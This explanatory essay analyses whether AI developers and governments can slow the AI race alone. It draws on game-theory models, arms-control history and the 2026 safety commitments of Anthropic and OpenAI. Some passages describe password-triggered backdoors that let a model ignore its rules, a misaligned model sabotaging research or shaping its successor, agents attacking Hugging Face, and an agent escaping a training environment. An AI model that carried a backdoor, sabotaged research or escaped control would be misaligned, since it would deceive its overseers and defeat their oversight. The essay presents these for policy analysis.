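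Diplomacy can matter even when a government offers only words. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) models crises in which a threatened state can build arms, realign its alliances or strike first, as well as back down or stand firm. In the model, an adversary's words alone can change what the state believes about the adversary's intentions. But determined states sometimes conceal their intentions even when revealing them would prevent a war, so a rival has reason to discount friendly words. Patell and Guest see more value in regular talks, which renew American assurances as governments change and help the United States find out whether its rivals believe them.

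### Non-aggression clauses and shared benefits

AI developers publish model specifications, or constitutions, that set out how their models should behave. Barnett and Scher ask whether a developer could signal peaceful intentions by adding a non-aggression clause. Patell and Guest suggest a similar clause on respecting other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already pledged to do in the UN Charter. A model that followed this clause would refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty.

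Companies write most of these rules, but a rival may treat them as evidence about the state. The American military buys AI from the same companies. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power.

A rival could read the clause and test the public version of the model, but it could not easily tell whether the armed forces used the same version. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses a closely related idea, rules that require models to obey international agreements. It points out that a state could train a model to ignore these rules when given a password, or remove them later with further training. Such rules may also be hard to teach because agreements change.

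A later government could therefore abandon the clause in secret. Auditors and a public procedure for changing the rules would make this harder, but the rival would have to trust the auditors. Patell and Guest think the clause would be a useful signal even if it were fairly easy to evade. One reason to agree is that openly deleting the clause would warn a government's rivals.

A promise to share the benefits of AI raises the rival's payoff from coming second. In the prisoner's dilemma above, B gets 0 if it holds back while A races, and 1 if both race. If A promises B benefits worth 1.5 for holding back, and B believes the promise, B does better by holding back even if A races.

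Barnett and Scher consider such binding promises "likely technically infeasible" and suggest softer ones, such as setting aside computing power or model access for the other country. They pose this as a research question and do not claim that it works. B could easily check whether it had received the computing power, but not whether A would share the much larger gains that might come later. If A's government changed, the new one could cut off access within a day. Computing power could also help B build its own advanced AI, so A might prefer to share results, such as new medicines.

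### Commitments that are harder to undo

A government would be more convincing if it could not easily break its promises. The most complete reassurance would be what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes trampling extremely difficult or impossible. For example, the United States might build only AI systems that could not design decisive weapons, or that would refuse to design them no matter who asked.

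Nobody yet knows how to make an AI system refuse reliably. The rival would also have to confirm that every system it knew about had the right limits and that no secret system existed. Even a harmless-looking research model might make discoveries with military uses, or help build a successor without those limits. Patell and Guest also warn that a technique for locking in the behaviour of all later systems could lock in bad principles as permanently as good ones.

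An escrow arrangement needs less new technology. The United States would place valuable assets with a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. Because the penalty would not depend on voters or foreign opinion, Patell and Guest count escrow among the more promising signals. But if the United States got the assets back on a fixed date, it could wait until then and attack.

They suggest using AI chips to get around this. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely as long as it kept its promise. If it attacked, the host could seize or destroy them. A rival could verify that the chips were there, and a later American government could not recover them without the host's consent or a second military operation. But this would deter an attack only if the loss of the chips outweighed the gains from domination, and a country that AI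 had made far richer might not mind losing them.

Patell and Guest also consider "active shields", weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. These would reassure a rival only if they made up a large part of the American arsenal and neither side could deceive them about whether an attack had begun. A missile that disables itself on entering certain airspace is simpler, because it only has to determine its own location.

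Another possibility is an automatic penalty, such as a switch that cuts the power to military data centres when it detects an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran also had an automatic penalty, since UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But a false alarm could be disastrous, and a later government could build data centres without the switch.

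Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today. If a rival were certain both that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to use it, they believe the United States would struggle to prove its restraint and might need technical breakthroughs to do so. They are more hopeful about the more likely case, in which the rival is uncertain and the weaker measures may be enough.

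### Osgood's graduated steps

In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the psychologist Charles Osgood described an older strategy that doesn't require any single act to be convincing. He called it graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. Osgood noticed that the United States and the Soviet Union answered each other's hostile moves quickly, and he hoped that they would answer peaceful ones too. In The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he described a suitable step as peaceful in itself and a "template for equivalent activities on the other side".

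One of Osgood's rules, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), requires a state to announce each step publicly in advance, present it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invite the rival to respond. The state then carries out the step on schedule, even if the rival has promised nothing.

Under GRIT, the state keeps its ability to retaliate throughout, unlike in unilateral disarmament, where a state may weaken itself whatever its rival does. Matthew Bunn, in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), writes that each step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger the state's security, but large enough to show that something has changed. According to *Unilateral Initiatives*, an essay on the strategy, no step should be so large that the rival cannot reciprocate. Bidgood, a nonproliferation researcher, notes that Osgood's later list of criteria,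 from 1980, put much more weight on protecting a state whose rival takes advantage of it.

If the rival answers with a comparable step, the state takes a larger one. If the rival doesn't, Osgood wanted the state to keep taking steps for a considerable time, in different fields such as science, trade and culture. But the risk of each step should depend on how much the rival has reciprocated, so the state can continue without making ever larger concessions.

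Here is an invented example of how this might work with AI. State A runs a national AI project and has a seven-month lead over state B. In January, A announces that it will delay its next training run from March to April, and it invites B to respond with a step of its own choosing. In March, inspectors from a neutral country confirm that the run has not begun. A keeps its chips, staff and armed forces, so it could restart the project within a day and respond to an attack at any time.

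Suppose B delays its own project by a month. A's lead is still seven months, and both sides have gained a month for safety work. A then announces a two-month delay. If B matches it, the lead stays at seven months. If B doesn't delay, A's lead falls to five months, and A can stop delaying.

If B had ignored even the first delay, the lead would have fallen to six months. A could then have continued with steps that cause no delay, such as publishing safety research. If the two projects advance equally fast, A's lead shrinks only when B does not respond, and A decides in advance how much of that lead to risk.

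B could observe A's announcements and read the inspectors' report, but it could not be sure that A had no second project elsewhere. The step is safe for A because A can restart within a day, but this also makes it less reassuring to B, since A's next government could restart just as quickly.

The strategy may also become harder to sustain as it succeeds. Bidgood cites Nicholas Wheeler's objection that nothing in GRIT ensures that a state which kept its word on small matters will keep it on larger ones, where the temptation to cheat is greater. In an AI race, a rival might match several one-month delays and then refuse the one just before superintelligence. Osgood's best-known apparent success, President Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear testing in 1963, involved no comparable prize.

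### Slowing every developer at home

A government can also regulate the race among its own companies. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 shortly after the employees' petition, offers four ways for the US government to do this. The project is a forecasting group concerned mainly with existential risk from AI.

The simplest option is a temporary pause. The government could require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none to train new models. Auditors could check this fairly easily. Companies could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently, and they might produce training data to use after the pause.

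A longer-lasting option is to divide up the companies' computing power. For example, companies might have to use at least 70% to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access would check how companies used their computers. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from others, since either could turn outside work into a hidden part of their own research.

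Companies would publish the code and results from that 25%, with limited exceptions, so the auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety research. A company that used the 25% to make its models more capable would do all the work and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of published work, which would make the safety research less relevant. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with about 5% and raising the share once the arrangement works.

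Instead of dividing up computing power, the government could restrict which models companies use for AI research. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, a much longer wait than Anthropic has adopted or Amodei wants the law to require. Auditors would examine what newer models were doing and judge whether it was AI research. The wait would also delay a misaligned model's chance to sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals.

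The AI Futures Project would prefer to limit risk itself, if the government could do this well. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might require that chance to stay below 1% a month. With three companies at that limit, the combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months. The project calls this threshold "enormously high" but offers it as an example of what the United States might achieve alone, compared with a 75% risk at full speed. The assessors would have to rely on judgement, so companies could pressure them, and a government could use their estimates to punish a company it disliked.

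A foreign rival could observe only part of this. It would notice if American companies stopped releasing better models, and it could read the published safety research. But unless it trusted auditors chosen by its adversary, it could not tell whether that research used 25% of the computing power or whether a secret government project was still running. A later government could also lift the rules quickly, especially if they rested on an executive order rather than a law, and the companies would still have their chips and staff.

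The AI Futures Project thinks the United States can slow down for a while without losing its lead. It estimates that the lead is about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from training on American models' outputs and using American algorithms. A pause would give Chinese developers less to copy and, like Anthropic's delay, leave time for better security, so the American lead might even grow.

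In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a MIRI paper, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues give a shorter estimate of around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They propose a global halt, reached in stages that begin with transparency and confidence-building measures. The AI Futures Project also prefers an international agreement, because it expects a slowdown by the United States alone to gain at most a year or so.

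Under this plan, the United States would slow down in the hope that China might too, out of concern for its own safety. The United States could tighten its limits if China slowed down, or loosen them if China sped up. If Chinese dominance became imminent, American companies would return to full speed. The Chinese government would have reason to welcome such a slowdown if it mainly feared an accident, but much less reason if it mainly feared American domination, because the plan is designed to keep the United States ahead.

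## The case that acting alone gives ground to rivals

Many critics of unilateral restraint agree that the race is dangerous. They object that a developer or government that slows down alone makes the race little safer and hands whatever it gives up to less careful rivals.

A company that slows down alone will soon be selling worse models than its rivals. It will earn less, so it can buy less computing power, and researchers who want to work on the most capable systems may leave. It will also lose influence over safety standards because, as Amodei acknowledges, a leading company does more to raise them than one that has fallen behind.

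If one company holds back alone, the direct effect on overall AI progress is very small. At the end of 2025, Google's best model was two points ahead of OpenAI's on Epoch AI's index, a lead of less than two months of progress. If Google had stopped for good while OpenAI carried on as before, AI would have reached each new level of capability less than two months late. If Anthropic, in third place, had stopped, there would have been no delay. The delays would be a little longer if companies learn from each other's work, because the others would then slow down too.

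A government can slow all its companies at once, which affects total progress more than one company slowing down alone would. The objection is that slowing down now uses up time the state may need more later. Suppose it has a seven-month lead and uses three months of it on a slowdown now. It then has only four months left when its developers are about to build AI that can do research without people, which may be when they most need time for testing. But saving the whole lead for the last stage is also risky, because the lead can vanish before then, for example if a spy steals a model's weights.

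### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the objection mathematically as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

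A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only with a safety level below *s* − Δ, so its expected payoff from winning is just under *s* − Δ. If the follower lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

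The table shows the result for two sizes of lead and two levels of enmity. A lead of 0.2 means the follower's safety level must be 0.2 below the leader's just to catch up.

| | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of 0.2 | Safety 0.4, 60% chance of disaster | Safety 0.2, 80% chance of disaster |
| Lead of 0.4 | Safety 0.8, 20% chance of disaster | Safety 0.4, 60% chance of disaster |

The case against giving up a lead is clearest when a leader at an enmity of 0.5 lets its lead shrink from 0.4 to 0.2. It then has to halve its safety level to stay in front, and the chance of disaster triples. But halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. Only the follower's enmity matters, because the follower decides whether to overtake. A leader can therefore be more cautious and still stay in front if it makes defeat less frightening for its rival, which is the purpose of the reassurances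 that Patell and Guest propose.

More teams make the race more dangerous. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, everyone knows them and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Knowing these capabilities can also increase the danger. If two teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, the chance is 50%. The risk is higher when capabilities are known because teams that discover they are level drop all their precautions. Publishing how fast a company is advancing, as METR did for Anthropic, could have a similar effect if it showed that the race was close.

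There is also a possible reply to the objection within the model. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Suppose instead that both teams have an enmity of 0.5, and that the leader, ahead by 0.2, commits to complete safety before the follower chooses. The follower can then win with a safety level just under 0.8 and has no reason to go lower, so the chance of disaster falls from 60% to about 20%. The leader loses the race, but its expected payoff is 0.4 either way. With a lead of only 0.1, committing would raise its expected payoff from 0.2 to 0.45.

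So a careful developer can make the world safer even by losing the race, if its rival was careless only because it was in a hurry. A rival that doesn't believe in the danger would stay careless. If a third team were close behind the rival, those two would race each other and much of the benefit would disappear. The reply is therefore more persuasive for a race between two states than for one among many companies.

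The model leaves out several complications that Armstrong and colleagues mention: teams might be unsure of each other's capabilities and safety levels, enmity might differ between pairs of teams, and a real race would unfold over time. Teams in the model also can't copy the leader's technology or use its safety research. In reality, a leader that slows down gives its followers less to copy, and what it learns about safety may make their AI safer too. No one knows how to convert a lead in months into the model's units, so its percentages are not forecasts.

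A newer model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, allows for the possibility that losing control of AI would do more harm than winning the race would do good. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the model's four possible outcomes. In the first three, both sides pause, both race, or both would rather pause but each fears that the other will take advantage. Critics of unilateral restraint fear the fourth, "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. According to the column, the way out of Subversion is for the laggard to see a catastrophe as more harmful, and cutting off its chips does not have the same effect.

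### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic has used the case against acting alone to justify changing its own rules. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy required it to pause training "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise.

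The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

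Anthropic's recommendations for all developers can be much stricter than its own commitments. One example is an AI system that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not misuse or steal it. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to more uses of the model.

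GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives a second reason for the change. Under the old policy, concluding that a model had become dangerous could lead to very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to reach that conclusion. A pledge to pause can therefore make a company less honest about its risks.

Anthropic did keep some promises to delay, but they depend on what its competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, which could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or have dramatically accelerated AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If all competitors with such models can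 make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If only one competitor adopts a better precaution at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to match it but need not delay.

A leader that follows these rules uses its lead to work on safety, much as the leader does in the race model. But the rules don't require Anthropic to delay when it is level with a careless rival, which is when the chance of disaster in the race model is highest. Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI on Artificial Analysis's index in October would hardly count as clear evidence that no competitor was close.

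Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, each time changing the definition of dangerous capabilities, the rules on external review or both. None of the revisions restored the old pledge. Version 3.1, in April, also made explicit that Anthropic may still pause when the policy doesn't require it to. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, describes the situation Anthropic fears as one that "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up its pledge because of what it expected rivals to do, before any of them had forced it to choose.

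The change divided people who care about AI safety. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for it, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments, but concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on LessWrong replied that the old text was clearly unconditional and called the change "massive". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also disliked the loss of firm commitments, though he thought it better to break them openly than quietly later.

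Anthropic has since delayed training without any pledge to do so, most recently in November. But its restraint is now harder to predict, because rivals can no longer plan around a rule for when it would stop. That may change, because Anthropic intends to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

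### OpenAI's clause about rival releases

OpenAI has also planned for the possibility that a rival is less careful. Its *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, the framework requires safeguards even during development.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to the framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if "another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

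The argument is that once a dangerous system is on the market, withholding a similar but safer one protects few people. This is a better reason to release a model than to train a more capable one, since a new model may add dangers that the rival's does not have. The argument also depends on OpenAI's judgement of the overall risk while it would be losing customers to the rival.

The conditions prevent OpenAI from lowering its requirements all the way to the rival's level. But if every developer had such a clause, a single release by the least careful one could lower the requirements for all of them. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

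### Washington's refusal to slow down

The US government rejects a slowdown. Within three days of Amodei's September essay, President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, The New Indian Express reports. He also said "whoever wins AI, wins". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China led in AI, "nothing else would matter". Leavy thinks Trump is right about what is at stake, in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026).

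If the danger is a hoax, a slowdown has a downside and no benefit. But OpenAI's agents did attack Hugging Face, so the danger is at least partly real, although nobody can be sure how much worse a more capable swarm would be. The claim that the winner takes everything is harder to answer, because even someone who takes the danger seriously might accept a large risk to avoid permanent defeat. But a country wins only if it can control the AI it has built, and haste makes control less likely.

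The administration's words may also make the race more dangerous, because a Chinese official who hears that the winner takes everything has more reason to fear an American victory. In the race model, that fear raises the follower's enmity and lowers the level of safety the leader can maintain.

China's reaction to Amodei's essay was hostile too. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". Amodei had asked the United States to slow down and keep its controls on chip exports to China, so Chinese readers had some reason to see the proposal as a plan to stay ahead.

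The Trump administration has taken some precautions that don't require anyone to slow down. Trump and several leading AI companies have signed an agreement under which the companies will police themselves, and the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### How much of its lead the United States would lose

Critics of a slowdown often assume that China would keep its pace and eventually overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues, like the AI Futures Project, that much of China's speed comes from following the United States. It compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind another to avoid the wind. ChinaTalk puts them six to seven months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow.

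A limit on computing power or on the use of AI in AI research would reduce the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Computing power has diminishing returns. If each step up in capability takes four times as much computing power, a company that gives up half of its supply falls half a step behind.

Another option is to let companies keep building new models but make them wait longer before releasing them to the public. If copying American models saves Chinese developers six months, an extra six-month wait would set them back about as much as it set back American users, so the gap between the two countries' best available models might not change. But as ChinaTalk acknowledges, the wait would not slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies. It would also do little to stop Chinese developers from learning through espionage or published research.

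China may not be trying to overtake the United States in AI models soon. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production and accepts that its models may lag until then. In the meantime, it can use AI in manufacturing and infrastructure, where it is already strong. If this is right, delaying American models by a few months would not decide the contest, although a longer delay might tempt China to change its plan.

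Anthropic has warned democracies against "squandering" their lead in AI. But it also calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models, and credits American export controls with defending the democracies' advantage in it. A country that trains its models more slowly still has its chips, so it can speed up again if a rival gets close, as the AI Futures Project's plan would allow.

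In his September essay, Amodei argued that AI development could slow without the United States losing its lead, and that progress "will still seem fast". He was describing a slowdown that developers coordinate, so his argument does not show that one company can slow down alone without losing ground. According to a summary by Mowshowitz, who agrees with him, Amodei thinks the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to restrain it.

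Whether a country can slow from very fast to somewhat fast without losing much of its lead depends on how fast its rival is moving. Suppose American AI is improving by 28 points a year on Epoch AI's scale, double the recent rate, and China is 8 points behind. If Chinese AI is improving by 14 points a year and the United States slows to 20, the American lead still grows by 6 points a year. But if Chinese AI is also improving by 28 points a year, the same slowdown shrinks the lead by 8 points a year, and it is gone in 12 months. China's shortage of chips makes it less likely to reach that pace, because automated research needs computing power too, but a stolen American model could help it catch up.

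## Whether rivals answer restraint with restraint

Supporters and critics of slowing down alone disagree mostly about how a rival will respond. If the rival also slows down, both sides gain time and neither falls behind, but if it carries on, the side that slowed down loses part of its lead. States have tried restraint with several kinds of weapons, and some AI developers have been trying it since the summer of 2026.

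### Four cases from arms control

In November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons. The United States destroyed its stocks by 1973 and kept only defensive research. It gave up little it valued, because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and doubted germs would be useful in battle. The Soviet Union could see American laboratories switch to other work but could not rule out a secret programme.

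At first the Soviet Union seemed to respond in kind. In 1971 it stopped insisting that a ban also cover chemical weapons, and in 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention. But the treaty did not provide for inspections, and within about two years the Soviet government was secretly expanding its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the programme only in 1992. Some of the scientists involved later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

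On August 6, 1985, the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. It went more than 18 months without testing, which was a real military sacrifice even though it had finished a series of tests just beforehand. The United States could check the halt fairly well. Seismometers outside the country could detect all but small explosions, and in 1986 the Soviet government let a private group of American scientists place instruments near its main test site in Kazakhstan. The Reagan administration still tested more than 20 times during the moratorium, because it wanted new warheads and thought deterrence required testing. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

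The nuclear initiatives of 1991 went much better. On September 27, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar cuts, and Boris Yeltsin added to them in January 1992. The two sides took thousands of warheads out of service. Neither could inspect the other's stockpiles, and the United States later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises.

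In April 2022, the United States pledged not to destroy satellites in missile tests. Russia had carried out such a test five months earlier and left more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris in orbit. The United States gave up little, since it had last destroyed a satellite in 2008 and kept its missiles. Other countries could easily check the pledge, because radar can detect the debris from a test. More than 30 countries made the same promise, but none of them had ever carried out such a test. The only other countries that have destroyed a satellite with a missile are China, Russia and India. When the UN General Assembly endorsed the pledge that December, by 155 votes to nine, China and Russia voted against it and India abstained.

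### What separated success from failure

Only the 1991 cuts drew a prompt and largely genuine response from the main rival. Ease of verification does not explain the difference, because the United States ignored the Soviet test moratorium even though it could verify the moratorium much better than either side could verify the 1991 cuts.

The size of the sacrifice doesn't explain it either. The Soviet Union gave up something valuable in 1985 and got nothing back.

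A better explanation is that both sides already preferred joint cuts to keeping their own weapons, as in a stag hunt. By 1991 short-range nuclear weapons had lost most of their purpose because Soviet troops were leaving eastern Europe. A failed coup in Moscow that August had also left both governments afraid of losing control of warheads scattered across the Soviet republics. Bush's announcement gave the Soviet Union reason to expect that its own cuts would not leave it exposed.

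In 1985, the Reagan administration preferred to test nuclear weapons whether or not the Soviet Union did. After 1972, the Soviet Union likewise preferred to develop biological weapons whether or not the United States did. Both governments had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, in which a rival's restraint is only an opportunity to gain an advantage. The Biological Weapons Convention also had no verification, so the Soviet Union could claim to have given up biological weapons while it continued to develop them.

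A rival's goals can also change. Gorbachev announced another test moratorium in October 1991, and this time the United States followed within about a year, after Congress forced the president to accept a halt. By then the Cold War was over and new warheads seemed less urgent.

Four well-known cases can't establish a rule, and AI differs from all of them because its military and commercial value is still growing. A government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance will probably treat a rival's pause as the Reagan administration treated the Soviet pause. The best hope for mutual restraint like that of 1991 is a shared fear of losing control of AI. The attacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026 gave developers some reason for that fear.

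### How American developers responded

OpenAI was already showing caution before Amodei called for a slowdown in his September 12 essay. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" in August. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), published on September 11, describes a company meeting at which Sam Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rivals. So OpenAI and Anthropic may have been reacting to the same accidents more than to each other.

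The responses after the essay differ in whether anyone did anything and in whether it slowed AI development:

| Response | Act or words | Effect on the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI promises to match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators (September) | Words, until evaluators start work | None directly |
| OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models (September) | Act | Slowed OpenAI for a time |
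| OpenAI writes safety cases before some training runs | Act, but hard to see from outside | Could delay a run |
| OpenAI publishes its perplexity scores (November 22) | Act | None directly |
| Jakub Pachocki proposes shared limits (November 22) | Words | None until developers agree on a limit |
| Altman and Greg Brockman endorse limits (November 30) | Words | None until developers agree on a limit |
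| Google releases four models (from mid-October) | Act, but not restraint | Keeps up the pressure on rivals |

The September pause is OpenAI's strongest example of restraint. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". But OpenAI paused after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment, so it would have had reason to stop even if Anthropic had done nothing.

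OpenAI's safety cases are more like a lasting change in conduct. The company now prepares a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, before certain reinforcement-learning runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. In Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*, Altman says that older safety policies were mostly about releasing finished models, while the new approach also covers models in development. He adds that "pacing" does not mean "stopping". A rival cannot tell whether a safety case has ever delayed a run, or how often.

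### Pachocki's shared limits

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Pachocki made the most specific proposal of the autumn. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, defined by a measure they can all track, and to stay below it until they can monitor AI behaviour better. One possible milestone for better monitoring is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning.

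He prefers to measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity. A model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over the whole text, and lower scores are better.

On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the later model. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, which is a probability of about 50%, but he doesn't know what they will be. He also thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining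 as soon as 2027.

The scores are hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word, which lowers their score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that −ln *p* adds up to 76 for each. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, the first scores 0.76 and the second scores 0.58, which would already have passed a limit of 0.70. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but the scores would still be hard to compare because the companies trained on different data.

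Perplexity also misses much of what makes a model capable. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training, including the shift to reasoning models, so a limit on perplexity alone would not have slowed it. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and proposes combining perplexity with other measurements.

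Rivals have so far responded mainly by criticising the perplexity score that OpenAI proposed for setting limits. Google DeepMind researchers say that a low score doesn't prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief says that companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Both points are right, but neither is a reason to reject limits altogether. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that no comparable scores were available from other developers when OpenAI published its own.

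Publishing the scores put OpenAI at a disadvantage by giving competitors a clearer picture of its position. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thanked OpenAI for disclosing more than Anthropic had. This may be a small example of Amodei's race to the top, but it is evidence that OpenAI is willing to be open, not that it is willing to stop. Without a limit, such openness could make the race more dangerous, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

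### Altman and Brockman's statement

On November 30, a few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first test would be whether people could still monitor what the models do.

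They want these limits even for a perfectly aligned system, because it too could escape human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. They also complain that OpenAI must make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. A developer that prefers restraint as long as its rivals show it too, as in a stag hunt, would say this, but so could one that intended to race.

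Constantin notes that the statement does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that broke it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) identifies enforcement as the main difference between the two companies, because Amodei wants Congress to require his measures, while OpenAI doesn't explain what role the government would have. It is also doubtful that the statement was a response to Amodei's essay, since Pachocki had proposed most of it eight days earlier.

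A promise of restraint should persuade a rival less than an act of restraint. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is a 40% chance that OpenAI would really hold back. It also thinks there is a 90% chance that a sincere OpenAI would publish such a promise, and a 60% chance that an insincere one would, because a promise is easy to make. After reading the promise, Anthropic should raise its estimate from 40% to 50%, which makes restraint only as good as racing in the stag hunt above. Now suppose OpenAI instead delays a training run, which a sincere company would have a 50% chance of doing and an insincere one a 10% chance. Anthropic should then raise its estimate from 40% to 77%, which makes restraint clearly better.

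### Google keeps releasing models

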